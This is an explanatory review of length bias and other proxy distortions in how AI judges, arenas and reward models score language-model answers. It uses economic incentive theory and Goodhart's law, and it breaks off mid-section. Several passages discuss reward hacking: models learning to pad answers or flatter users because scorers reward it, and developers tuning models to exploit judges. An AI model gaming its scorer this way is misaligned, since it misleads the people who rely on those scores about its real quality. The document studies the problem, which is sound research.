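# Length bias and other proxy distortions in scoring language model outputs for quality

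## How language model outputs are scored, and what stands in for quality

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt, and anyone who builds, buys or studies such models needs a way to measure how good the replies are. Replies to multiple-choice questions are easy to score because a short script can compare the model's answer with the answer key. Many everyday requests have no single correct answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of 80 questions, one of which asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Older automatic measures, which count the words and phrases a reply shares with a reference text, fail on such a request because two excellent posts may have hardly a phrase in common.

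Evaluators rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for quality, such as a user's vote or another language model's verdict. These proxies track quality to some degree, but they are also affected by an answer's length, layout and authorship, so a score can rise without the answers getting better.

Quality cannot be observed directly. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, uses the psychological term "construct" for properties like this, which, like intelligence, a tester has to infer from performance. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it claims to measure. This is hard to establish for open-ended answers because an evaluator has nothing independent to check the test against. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, make this point for legal work. Court outcomes cannot serve as the standard, because a strong brief can lose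 on bad facts. One grading method also cannot show whether another is right, since each amounts to its own definition of quality.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists three groups that act on human ratings: providers watch them for signs that a new release has got worse, buyers pick models from public leaderboards, and developers train models on the ratings. Companies also use language models as graders in content moderation and industrial quality control, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026).

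### Votes, AI judges and reward models

Human votes come mostly from arenas, public sites where users compare two anonymous models' answers. The best known, Chatbot Arena, began collecting votes in April 2023, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put its total at over 3 million. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

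Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because they reasoned that so many different people would never apply one marking scheme consistently. Later data support them, showing that voters became harder to please but still put the models in the same order. Chen and colleagues examined about 1.26 million arena votes on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. In fourteen pairs that came up often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

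Votes are slow and expensive to collect. An alternative is an AI judge, a language model that grades the answers ("LLM-as-a-judge" in most papers). Zheng and colleagues described three ways to set one up: show it two answers and ask which is better, show it one answer and ask for a score, or give it a reference solution to grade against. They found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That result gave AI judges credibility, but it measures agreement with what people prefer. If people are biased toward long answers, a judge with the same bias will agree with them often.

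A reward model is typically a language model modified to output a single number instead of text (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). Developers fit it to human preferences and then use its number to train or select other models. A pairwise judge reads both answers together, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately and the higher score wins (*JudgeBench*, 2024). The order of the answers therefore cannot affect the scores of a reward model that works this way, but their length can.

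### From two answers to a verdict, a win rate and a rating

An example from Zheng and colleagues shows the steps. A user asks about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model without any chat training, returns three near-copies of one line about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, which the researchers had tuned on conversations, returns a numbered list on interest rates, inflation and employment, with an explanation under each heading. GPT-4 is then given both answers. Its output describes LLaMA's answer as repetitive and lacking clear examples, describes Vicuna's as more helpful, relevant and detailed, and names Vicuna the winner.

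Few people would dispute the result, but the winning answer is also several times longer, and "detailed" can describe either substance or length. A judge can also pick the right winner without assessing the content reliably. GPT-4 called Vicuna's answer accurate, although in its first example bond purchases push mortgage rates up, when they normally push rates down.

To get from one verdict to a measure of the model, the evaluator repeats the comparison over many prompts against a fixed opponent, the baseline. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

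$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\,[f(z_m, z_b, x)]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *z_m* and *z_b* are the answers of the model and the baseline, and *f* is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the judge prefers the model's answer, 0 if it prefers the baseline's, or a probability in between. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over prompts. Verdicts of 1, 1, 0 and 0.6 on four prompts give a win rate of 65%. A model compared with itself scores 50%.

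A win rate depends on the baseline, and an arena has no baseline. Dozens of models meet in pairs, some pairs often and others hardly at all. To turn such results into one list, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model *m* gets a single strength rating *ξ_m*, and the chance that *m* beats a rival *m′* depends only on the gap between their ratings:

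$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each have a one in two chance of winning. A lead of 1.1 gives the higher-rated model about a three in four chance, and a lead of 2.2 gives it nine in ten. So if model A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, the formula gives A a nine in ten chance of beating C, even if A and C have never been compared. The arena's software picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Because only the gaps between ratings matter, it can fix one model at zero and measure the others from it. The site used to publish Elo ratings, the chess rating system, but switched to Bradley–Terry ratings because they are better for statistical estimation.

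The formula does not account for why voters preferred an answer, so a model rises in the ranking the same way whether its answers win because they are correct or because they look thorough.

With several scorers in use, researchers need to know whether two of them put the same models in the same order. The usual tool is Spearman's rank correlation. Replace each score by its rank, take the difference *d* between the two ranks of each of the *n* items, and (when there are no ties) compute

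$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With three items, a scorer that swaps the top two gets 0.5. Dubois and colleagues prefer this rank correlation to an ordinary correlation because the relationship between win rates and arena ratings is not linear.

Yang and colleagues used the same measure to compare two ways of grading. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and asked practising attorneys to grade them. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 when the attorneys compared responses in pairs, and 0.150 when they marked each response against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. This strongly supports pairwise comparison, at least with these rubrics and with quality differences produced by prompting. Most evaluations have no intended order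 to compare with. A high correlation between two scorers shows only that they agree, and they may agree because both favour long answers.

### Three reasons why longer answers score higher

Length bias is a scorer's tendency to favour longer or shorter answers beyond what the difference in content justifies. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures it as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. The result is positive if the judge favours longer answers and negative if it favours shorter ones. Lukassen and colleagues found that AI judges from 2026 mark padded answers down, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo marked them up.

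A correlation between length and score does not by itself show bias, because at least three different things can produce it. Writers often confuse them.

Longer answers may score higher simply because they contain more of what the question asked for. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six AI judges marked answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations, mostly with an official answer or marking scheme. Within a single question, longer answers did score higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's, and the two families' average marks were 0.875 and 0.868 of the maximum. That gap would have been wide if the judges had rewarded length itself. They rewarded coverage of the marking criteria, and within one question, answers that cover more criteria tend to be longer. Judges without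 an official answer might still reward length itself.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, reach a similar view by splitting the win rate into two parts. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and grows with length. In one test, they repeated GPT-4's answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers that GPT-4 wrote under an instruction to be detailed won more often than its ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often. So length seems to raise the win rate largely by adding information. The judge may still overrate longer answers, since a reader who wanted a one-line reply may have no use for the extra information.

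A scorer that rewards padding is itself faulty. Testing for this fault requires lengthening an answer without improving it. Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and placed the rephrased list before the original. A judge that prefers the longer version is rewarding length alone. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two sets of pairs, one in which filler is added to an answer and one in which real content is cut off. Three of its five judges favoured length regardless of content. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised the filler but still preferred the complete answer to the truncated one, as a careful human marker would.

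For reward models, *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a similar standard using school mathematics questions, whose answers can be lengthened or shortened and stay correct. Length may affect the score, but wordiness alone should not raise a wrong answer above a right one. Data from ordinary use are harder to interpret. In clinical conversations, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred responses were systematically longer, even where they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety. This shows that preference and safety can diverge, but not that length was the cause, because length was not varied on its own.

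Learned padding is a property of the model being tested, not of its scorer. If long answers score well and developers train or select models by the score, the models come to write long answers. Hu and colleagues tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training raised the win rate, but by less when the test matched the baseline's answers to the model's in length, so only part of the gain came from length. Dubois and colleagues found signs of the same effect on the leaderboard of AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark with an AI judge. When they removed the effect of length, open models trained on human feedback dropped furthest. They call this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward length, though the leaderboard alone can't establish that.

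These explanations can be true at the same time, but they call for different responses. If longer answers win because they are more complete, adjusting for length removes deserved credit. If the scorer gives padded answers higher scores, evaluators need to replace it or correct its scores. If a model has learned to pad its answers, they will stay long until its developers change the training, even if the leaderboard is corrected.

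### Other distortions, and Goodhart's law

Length is only one of the features that can move a score without moving quality:

- **Formatting.** Headings, lists and other rich formatting sway both AI judges and people, according to research that Lukassen and colleagues review.
- **Order of presentation.** Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer for its place in the sequence. The standard precaution is to ask twice with the answers swapped.
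- **Authorship.** Self-preference, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines it, is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* also describes "preference leakage", a tilt towards particular model families.

A scorer with such weaknesses may still do little harm while nobody is trying to raise its scores. Thorough answers are often long, so length starts out as a passable sign of quality. Dubois and colleagues point out that it can lose this value once model builders optimise for the score. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about UK monetary policy in a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, claimed that a statistical regularity tends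 to break down once policymakers rely on it to control the economy.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) apply the idea to language models in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They treat benchmark scores and training reward signals as two versions of one problem, in which a proxy and its target diverge under pressure. They also warn that the resemblance does not prove a common cause, and that a symptom alone does not identify its mechanism.

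## Economic theory: why rewarding a partial measure shifts effort away from quality

Goodhart's law can result from a shift in effort. A worker whose pay depends on only some qualities of the work has a reason to put more effort into those and less into the rest. Economists worked this out for employees in the early 1990s. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to AI, treating the developer as the employer, the model as the worker and the evaluator's score as pay. Statisticians reach a related result without considering effort, by studying what happens when someone picks the top scorers on a measure that contains errors.

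### The multitask model

In what economists call a principal–agent problem, a principal wants an agent to do some work but cannot see the agent's effort, and so has to pay according to some measure of the results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, began by asking why fixed wages are so common when the theory of the time predicted that employers would tie pay to output wherever they could measure it.

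Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

In the model, the agent chooses an amount of effort for each task, *t* = (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), at a personal cost *C*(*t*). The effort is worth *B*(*t*) to the principal, who sees only noisy signals *x* = *μ*(*t*) + *ε*. The wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate *α_i* on each signal. The best contract solves

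$$\max_{t,\alpha}\; B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,\alpha^{\top}\Sigma\,\alpha \quad \text{where } t \text{ maximises } \alpha^{\top}\mu(t) - C(t)$$

Here *r* measures the agent's dislike of risk, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the noise. The last term of the objective is the cost of making the agent's income depend on luck. The condition on the right means that the agent considers the bonus and the cost of effort but not *B*.

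For the teacher there are two tasks, basic skills (1) and higher-order thinking (2), and only the first produces a signal. The best bonus rate on basic skills is then

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

The subscripts on *B* and *C* mark derivatives, so *B*₁ is the value of a little more basic-skills teaching. *C*₁₂ is positive when work on one task makes the other more tiring. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of higher-order teaching that each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra basic-skills teaching minus the value of the higher-order teaching it displaces. A noisy test raises the denominator, which lowers the bonus further.

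Suppose the test has no noise, so that the denominator is 1, and each unit of basic-skills teaching displaces half a unit of higher-order teaching. If both kinds are worth 1 per unit, the best bonus rate is 0.5. If higher-order teaching is worth 2, the best rate is zero, and if it is worth 3, the school would do best to penalise high test scores. Rewarding a measure can therefore be a mistake even when it accurately tracks something valuable. When the two tasks support each other, *C*₁₂ is negative and the formula gives a larger bonus than the test alone would justify.

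Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor spends no time on these. The burden of the work depends only on total hours, and the contractor will work some hours without a bonus. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads the contractor to put all the hours into speed, which makes the job worthless. Without a bonus, the contractor has no preference between the two uses of time and is willing to divide the hours as the homeowner asks. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

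The same paper offers an explanation for why a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. Independent contractors own the long-term assets that their work affects, so a strong reward for output does not lead them to neglect those assets. For a freelancer, that asset is presumably a reputation. A language model trained on a score that rises with length is also rewarded for writing more, but it has no reputation of its own to restrain it, though its developer has one.

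Prendergast (1999), reviewing research on incentives in firms, noted that recent empirical work had found such shifts of effort. Prendergast predicted that employers would seldom judge complex jobs by an explicit formula.

### Baker's distortion

In the multitask model, a precise measure can still be harmful. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, therefore describes a performance measure by two separate parameters, risk and distortion. Risk is the noise in the measure, and distortion depends on whether the measure responds to effort on different tasks in the same proportions as true value does.

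Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, sets out the geometry. Let true value be *V* = Σ*d_i a_i* and the performance measure be *P* = Σ*y_i a_i* + *ε*, where *a_i* is the effort on task *i*. If effort costs ½Σ*a_i*², an agent who earns *s* per unit of *P* chooses *a_i* = *s y_i*. Effort follows the measure's sensitivities *y*, whatever the true values *d* are. Baker's index of alignment is the cosine of the angle *β* between the two lists of numbers. Budde squares it:

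$$\varphi = \frac{\left(\sum d_i y_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum d_i^2\right)\left(\sum y_i^2\right)} = \cos^2\beta$$

The squared version, *φ*, is the share of the attainable surplus that the measure delivers when the agent is risk-neutral and the principal sets the best bonus rate.

Suppose accuracy in a piece of writing is worth 0.7 per unit of effort and elaboration 0.3. A measure that rewards both equally delivers 86% of the surplus, so moderately wrong weights lose little of it. A measure that rewards only elaboration delivers 16%. Padding can be added as a third activity with a true value of zero. If a measure weights accuracy and elaboration perfectly but also gives 1 per unit of padding, *φ* falls to 37%, and if it gives 0.3 per unit, *φ* is 87%. A scorer that slightly rewards padding may thus be a tolerable target, at least when padding takes as much effort as writing something useful,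 though it probably takes a language model less.

This angle depends on how the score and the value change when someone deliberately adds length. It differs from the correlation between score and quality in a set of existing answers. Length can be a passable sign of quality in such a set, but the set may contain no answers that were deliberately lengthened.

Budde also shows that the index changes when tasks interact. In one example, only the first of two tasks has value and the measure rewards both equally, which gives *φ* = ½. If work on each task makes the other easier, the same measure gives *φ* = ¾. The index depends on how close the agent's resulting effort comes to the ideal effort, so a lopsided measure can do reasonably well when improving one quality makes the others easier to improve.

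### Wang and Huang's model of a trained AI

Wang and Huang derive their main result from four axioms. First, output quality has *N* dimensions, where *N* is at least two. Second, the evaluation covers only *K* of them, with *K* < *N*. Third, the agent's effort responds to the evaluation. Fourth, effort is finite, so the amounts *e_i* devoted to each dimension add up to at most a budget *B*. Quality on each dimension, *q_i* = *g_i*(*e_i*), rises with effort at a diminishing rate. The developer values the output at Σ*w_i q_i*, where every weight *w_i* is positive.

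They add a further assumption that does much of the work. The AI behaves as if it maximised Σ*w̃_i g_i*(*e_i*), where the effective weights *w̃_i* mix the evaluator's weights *r_i* with the developer's:

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The letter *r* here does not refer to risk. The parameter *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the score drives the AI's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's own aims, which the AI took on in training. The AI need not calculate any of this for the model to apply, as long as it behaves as though it did.

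A short proof shows that unmeasured qualities get too little effort. The ratio of effective weight to true weight is 1 − *λ* for an unmeasured quality and 1 − *λ* plus a positive amount for a measured one, so unmeasured qualities always have the lowest ratio. For any set of weights, the best allocation makes the weighted return on a little more effort the same for every quality, since otherwise moving effort would help. If an unmeasured quality got at least as much effort as in the ideal allocation, which is the best one under the true weights, its return would be no higher than in the ideal. To equalise weighted returns, every measured quality would then need more effort than in the ideal, because its weight has risen relative to that of the unmeasured quality. The total would exceed the budget, so every unmeasured quality must get less effort than in the ideal. Because the ideal allocation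 is unique, true value falls.

The ratio in the proof is also their distortion index:

$$D_i = \frac{\tilde w_i}{w_i}$$

Wang and Huang propose computing the index before a model goes into use, to forecast which qualities will suffer. A developer would list the qualities, estimate their true weights by asking experts or users, find the evaluator's weights, and rank the qualities by their index. A high index means the model is likely to put too much effort into a quality, and a low index means it is likely to put in too little. Wang and Huang use the index to explain flattery as the result of reward models that overweight user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and they explain padded answers in the same way.

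### A worked example

Suppose an answer has two qualities, accuracy and elaboration, with true weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each grows as 2√*e*, and the budget is 1. The evaluator rewards only elaboration, with a weight of 1, and *λ* is 0.5.

With this growth curve, the return on further effort is the weight divided by √*e*, so returns are equal when effort is proportional to the square of the weight. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the ideal split is 0.49 to 0.09, which puts 0.84 of the budget into accuracy and 0.16 into elaboration. True value is 2(0.7√0.84 + 0.3√0.16), or about 1.52.

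The effective weights are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for accuracy and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 for elaboration. Their squares are 0.1225 and 0.4225, so accuracy gets 0.22 of the budget and elaboration 0.78. True value drops to 1.19 while the measured score rises from 0.79 to 1.76. Anyone who saw only the score would conclude that the answers had become much better. The index is 0.5 for accuracy and 2.17 for elaboration.

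The result depends heavily on *λ*:

| *λ* | Effort on accuracy | Effort on elaboration | True value | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.52 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.51 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.19 | 1.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.99 |

At *λ* = 0.1 the score rises by 29% and true value falls by less than 1%. Wang and Huang call gaming inevitable under any finite evaluation. This is true within their assumptions, but the theorem sets no minimum on the damage, so the loss could be anywhere from unnoticeable to ruinous.

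The example also shows two mistakes in what they derive from the index. They state that a quality with a higher index gets more effort than one with a lower index, but this holds only if the true weights are equal. At *λ* = 0.1, elaboration has the higher index, 1.23 against 0.90, but gets about a third as much effort as accuracy. They also state that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. If *λ* is 0.5 and the evaluator's weight on elaboration is lowered from 1 to 0.1, elaboration's index is 0.67, yet it still gets 0.25 of the budget, against an ideal 0.16. The budget is fixed, and accuracy, which the evaluator ignores, gets less than its ideal share, so elaboration must get more. With this growth curve, the index correctly ranks qualities by how far each departs from its ideal share, but the threshold between too little and too much effort is a weighted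 average of all the indices rather than 1.

A second theorem concerns AI agents that use tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a quality to check, and that many pairs of tools add another, since one tool's output may be the wrong input for the other. If every pair counts, ten tools bring 55 qualities and twenty bring 210. An evaluation team that covers three qualities per tool would cover 55% of them with ten tools and 29% with twenty. Wang and Huang conclude that gaming gets worse as tools are added. Their assumptions imply the fall in coverage but not worse gaming, because the loss depends on how much the uncovered qualities matter, and most of the 210 may matter very little.

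### When the measure is the goal plus an error

Choosing among finished answers or models involves no shift of effort. For example, a developer may have a model write a hundred answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or a buyer may pick the top model on a leaderboard. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse such selection by writing the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, the goal plus an error. They find that what happens to *G* among the candidates with the highest *M* as selection gets stricter depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

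Strict selection on a measure is safe if the goal and the measurement error are independent and normally distributed. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top candidates falls very slowly, while their average value on the goal keeps rising. When the error's variance is a quarter of the goal's, each additional point of score corresponds on average to a gain of about 0.8 points in the goal.

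Selecting candidates by a measure of a goal can backfire when the goal has an upper limit and the measure's error doesn't. If the error is exponentially distributed, the average goal value among the selected candidates rises as selection gets stricter, then levels off. If the error follows a power law, very large errors are more common than under an exponential distribution, and the average rises and then falls. An extremely high score is then almost certainly due to an extremely large error, so the score no longer carries any information about the goal, and the strictest selection does no better than a random draw. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the measure and the goal correlate at 0.9, one should keep at least the top 49% of candidates. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of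 0.99995.

If quality is also unbounded, the correlation between score and quality among the highest-scoring outputs depends on whether quality or error has the thicker tail. It approaches 1 when extreme quality is more common than extreme error.

If the error is independent of the goal, as assumed so far, selection cannot do worse on average than no selection, because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of scoring above the cutoff. Selection can make the average outcome worse only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has thicker tails where quality is low. Selecting more strictly on the measure then lowers the expected value of the goal without limit.

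They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose test underestimates how much users get hooked on what they see. Across a wide range of settings, the test result and the true result correlate at 0.8, which would have reassured most evaluators. Yet of 100,000 settings, the one with the best test result scores 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the one with the best true result. They offer this only as a suggestive toy model.

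Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look more closely at dependence between the goal and the measure's error. With normal distributions, dependence changes little. If the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising under selection even though its correlation with the measure fades, which they call benign Goodhart. In their other case, large errors go with low values of the goal, and selection pushes the goal to its minimum. Unexpectedly, the goal falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. Thick error tails are therefore a reliable sign of danger only when the error is independent of the goal.

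Correctness has a ceiling, but an answer can always be longer, so length bias resembles the case of a bounded goal and an unbounded error. A reward model's score may have no upper limit, in which case the resemblance could be close. Win rates and marks out of ten are bounded, so the results about extreme tails do not apply literally to them. The dependence between the length error and quality may matter more. If a model pads most when it does not know the answer, the error is largest where quality is lowest, which is the harmful case.

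### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) sorts the ways a proxy can fail under optimisation pressure into four variants. Majka and El-Mhamdi say this usefully separates the cases but does not fully formalise them.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy is a noisy measure of the goal, so selecting for high proxy scores also selects for cases where the proxy overstates quality. If the scorer favors length, someone who keeps the highest-scoring of twenty drafts gets one that is probably better than average and probably also longer than its quality warrants.

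In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy reaches values at which its earlier relationship with quality no longer holds. Lengthening an answer from 50 words to 300 may add a needed explanation, but lengthening one from 2,000 to 5,000 seldom does. A scorer fitted to short answers can't learn this difference because its data includes no long ones.

The causal variant arises when the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, capable models may write longer answers because they have more information to include, but instructing a weak model to write longer answers doesn't give it more information.

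The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own aims, such as a developer who tunes a model to write long answers because a leaderboard's judge gives them higher scores.

The variants can occur together, but they require different remedies. More accurate scoring reduces the regressional effect but does little against a developer who looks for the remaining weaknesses.

### How far the theory applies to language models

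Several assumptions of the multitask model hold for a language model in training. Answers have more than one quality, scorers capture some better than others, and training shifts behaviour towards what scores well. But a language model earns no wage and does not dislike risk, so the denominator in the teacher formula, which shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy, has no obvious meaning for it. This matters little to the argument. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their results do not depend on risk aversion, and Wang and Huang leave it out.

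The assumption of a fixed budget is more doubtful. In the worked example, elaboration crowds out accuracy because the total cannot grow, but a model that writes a longer answer also uses more computation. If the split stays distorted but the budget rises from 1 to 1.63, true value returns to 1.52. Long answers from a model trained on a length-biased score could therefore be as good as the short ones they replaced. They would still cost more to produce and take longer to read, but a comparison of quality alone would not show this harm.

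Wang and Huang concede that reasoning that improves a measured quality may also improve an unmeasured one, which would reduce the distortion, as in Budde's example. In the teacher formula, whether the bonus should be large, small or negative depends on how strongly accuracy and elaboration support or displace each other, which is an empirical question for language models.

Their theorem also requires that some quality has no effect on the score. Wang and Huang suggest that any single overall score meets this condition, because it compresses many qualities into one number. But if a single score adds up the qualities with the true weights, Baker's angle is zero and nothing is distorted. A reward model that reads the whole answer presumably gives accuracy some weight, and the realistic worry is that it gives too little.

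The index needs three inputs, but Wang and Huang report none of them for any actual model and leave empirical tests to future work. An evaluator of open-ended answers does not know the true weights *w_i*, and the true weight on padding may be zero, in which case the index divides by zero. The evaluator's weights *r_i* are supposed to come from differentiating the reward model, but software does this with respect to the numbers that encode the input text, and none of those numbers represents accuracy. Experiments that change one quality and hold the others fixed are more practical, and Wang and Huang recommend them for scorers whose inner workings are hidden.

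The hardest input to estimate is *λ*. The proposed method compares a model's behaviour under evaluation with its behaviour otherwise. A model that has learned to pad its answers will pad them in both situations, so the comparison would give a *λ* near zero even if the score has thoroughly distorted the model. The remaining weight, 1 − *λ*, belongs to aims the model adopted from its developer. If it learned those aims from training on the same biased scores, the two parts of the formula can't be distinguished.

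Based on the multitask model, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend grouping tasks into jobs so that one worker does what is easy to measure and another does the rest. A strong reward for the measurable tasks then does not draw effort away from the others. Splitting jobs this way is awkward for a school but easier for an AI developer, who can run several copies of a model under different instructions. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, prove that, under conditions they specify, combining such copies can produce outputs that no single reward could elicit from one copy. They illustrate this with GPT models compiling lists of references, but did not test whether combining copies reduces padding.

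The economic theory applies only when somebody is trying to raise the score. If an AI judge overrates long answers but no developer trains or tunes a model against that judge, no effort shifts away from quality and the answers don't change. In the worked example, this is the case *λ* = 0. The judge's score of 0.79 is a poor guide to the answer's true value of 1.52, and the judge might rank the answer below a wordier and worse one, but the answer's quality has not fallen. A buyer who relies on the ranking may choose the wrong model. This is a selection problem of the kind El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe, and it is mild when there are only a few dozen models to choose from. Evidence that a judge favours length therefore does not by itself show that Goodhart's law is at work. The theory also does not predict which judges will overrate long answers, or by how much.

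## Controlled tests of whether AI judges reward length and presentation

If lengthening an answer without improving it changes a judge's verdict, the edit caused the change. Such edits are hard to make because most changes to a text affect more than one thing about it.

In an early test, Zheng and colleagues (2023) checked whether AI judges preferred answers with padded lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two. The sample is tiny, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. Length bias therefore varies from judge to judge, and a result for one judge is a poor guide to how another will behave.

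### Padding an answer and cutting one short

The *MT-Bench* test used only padding, while *Judging the Judges*, by the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik, tested both padding and truncation. The study ran between April and June 2025 with five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 3.3-70B from Meta. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178, that was meant to add elaboration but no new facts. Another 25 pairs each consisted of a full answer of about 485 words and the same answer cut to about 182.

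A judge that rewards length itself would pick the longer text in both sets, while one that rewards content would pick it only in the second, where the shorter text lacks something. Soumik scores the padded pairs by subtracting the share in which the judge chose the shorter answer from the share in which it chose the longer one, so zero means no overall preference.

Llama (+0.44), Gemini Pro (+0.40) and Gemini Flash (+0.24) favoured padding, while GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude (−0.12) did not. On the truncated pairs, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So the first three could still tell complete answers from truncated ones, and the other two did not penalise long answers in general.

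With 50 pairs and no ties, these scores have a margin of error of about 0.27 either way. The preference for length is therefore clear for Llama and Gemini Pro, probable for Gemini Flash, and undetermined for the other two. Claude's apparent preference for brevity could easily be noise. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be expanded came out shorter than the original, and Soumik scored those pairs by actual length.

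A much larger study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), seems to contradict these results. It tested 21 judges on the existing answers in MT-Bench and measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, including the two that most clearly preferred padding in Soumik's test, Llama 3.3-70B (0.001) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.003).

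The two measures test different things. A correlation on existing answers does not hold quality fixed, so a judge could overrate length and still show no correlation if the longer answers in the set were often worse. The correlation therefore does not support Norman and colleagues' recommendation that people who validate judges stop emphasizing length bias. They make this recommendation despite cautioning that their figure comes from one judging prompt and one way of measuring length.

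### Newer judges and the penalty for padding

The results of a padding test depend heavily on which of the two answers is padded. CALM, an earlier collection of bias tests, padded only the worse answer. A judge biased against padding appears perfectly robust in such a test, because its bias favours the correct verdict. Lukassen and colleagues reused CALM's material in October 2026 but also padded the better answer.

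Their padding test has 500 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Each comes with two answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, both correct and complete, one clearer than the other. Judges sometimes change their minds for no reason, so the researchers also sent each original prompt twice. Their measure of bias is

$$E = \text{share of verdicts the edit changes} - \text{share of verdicts a plain repeat changes}$$

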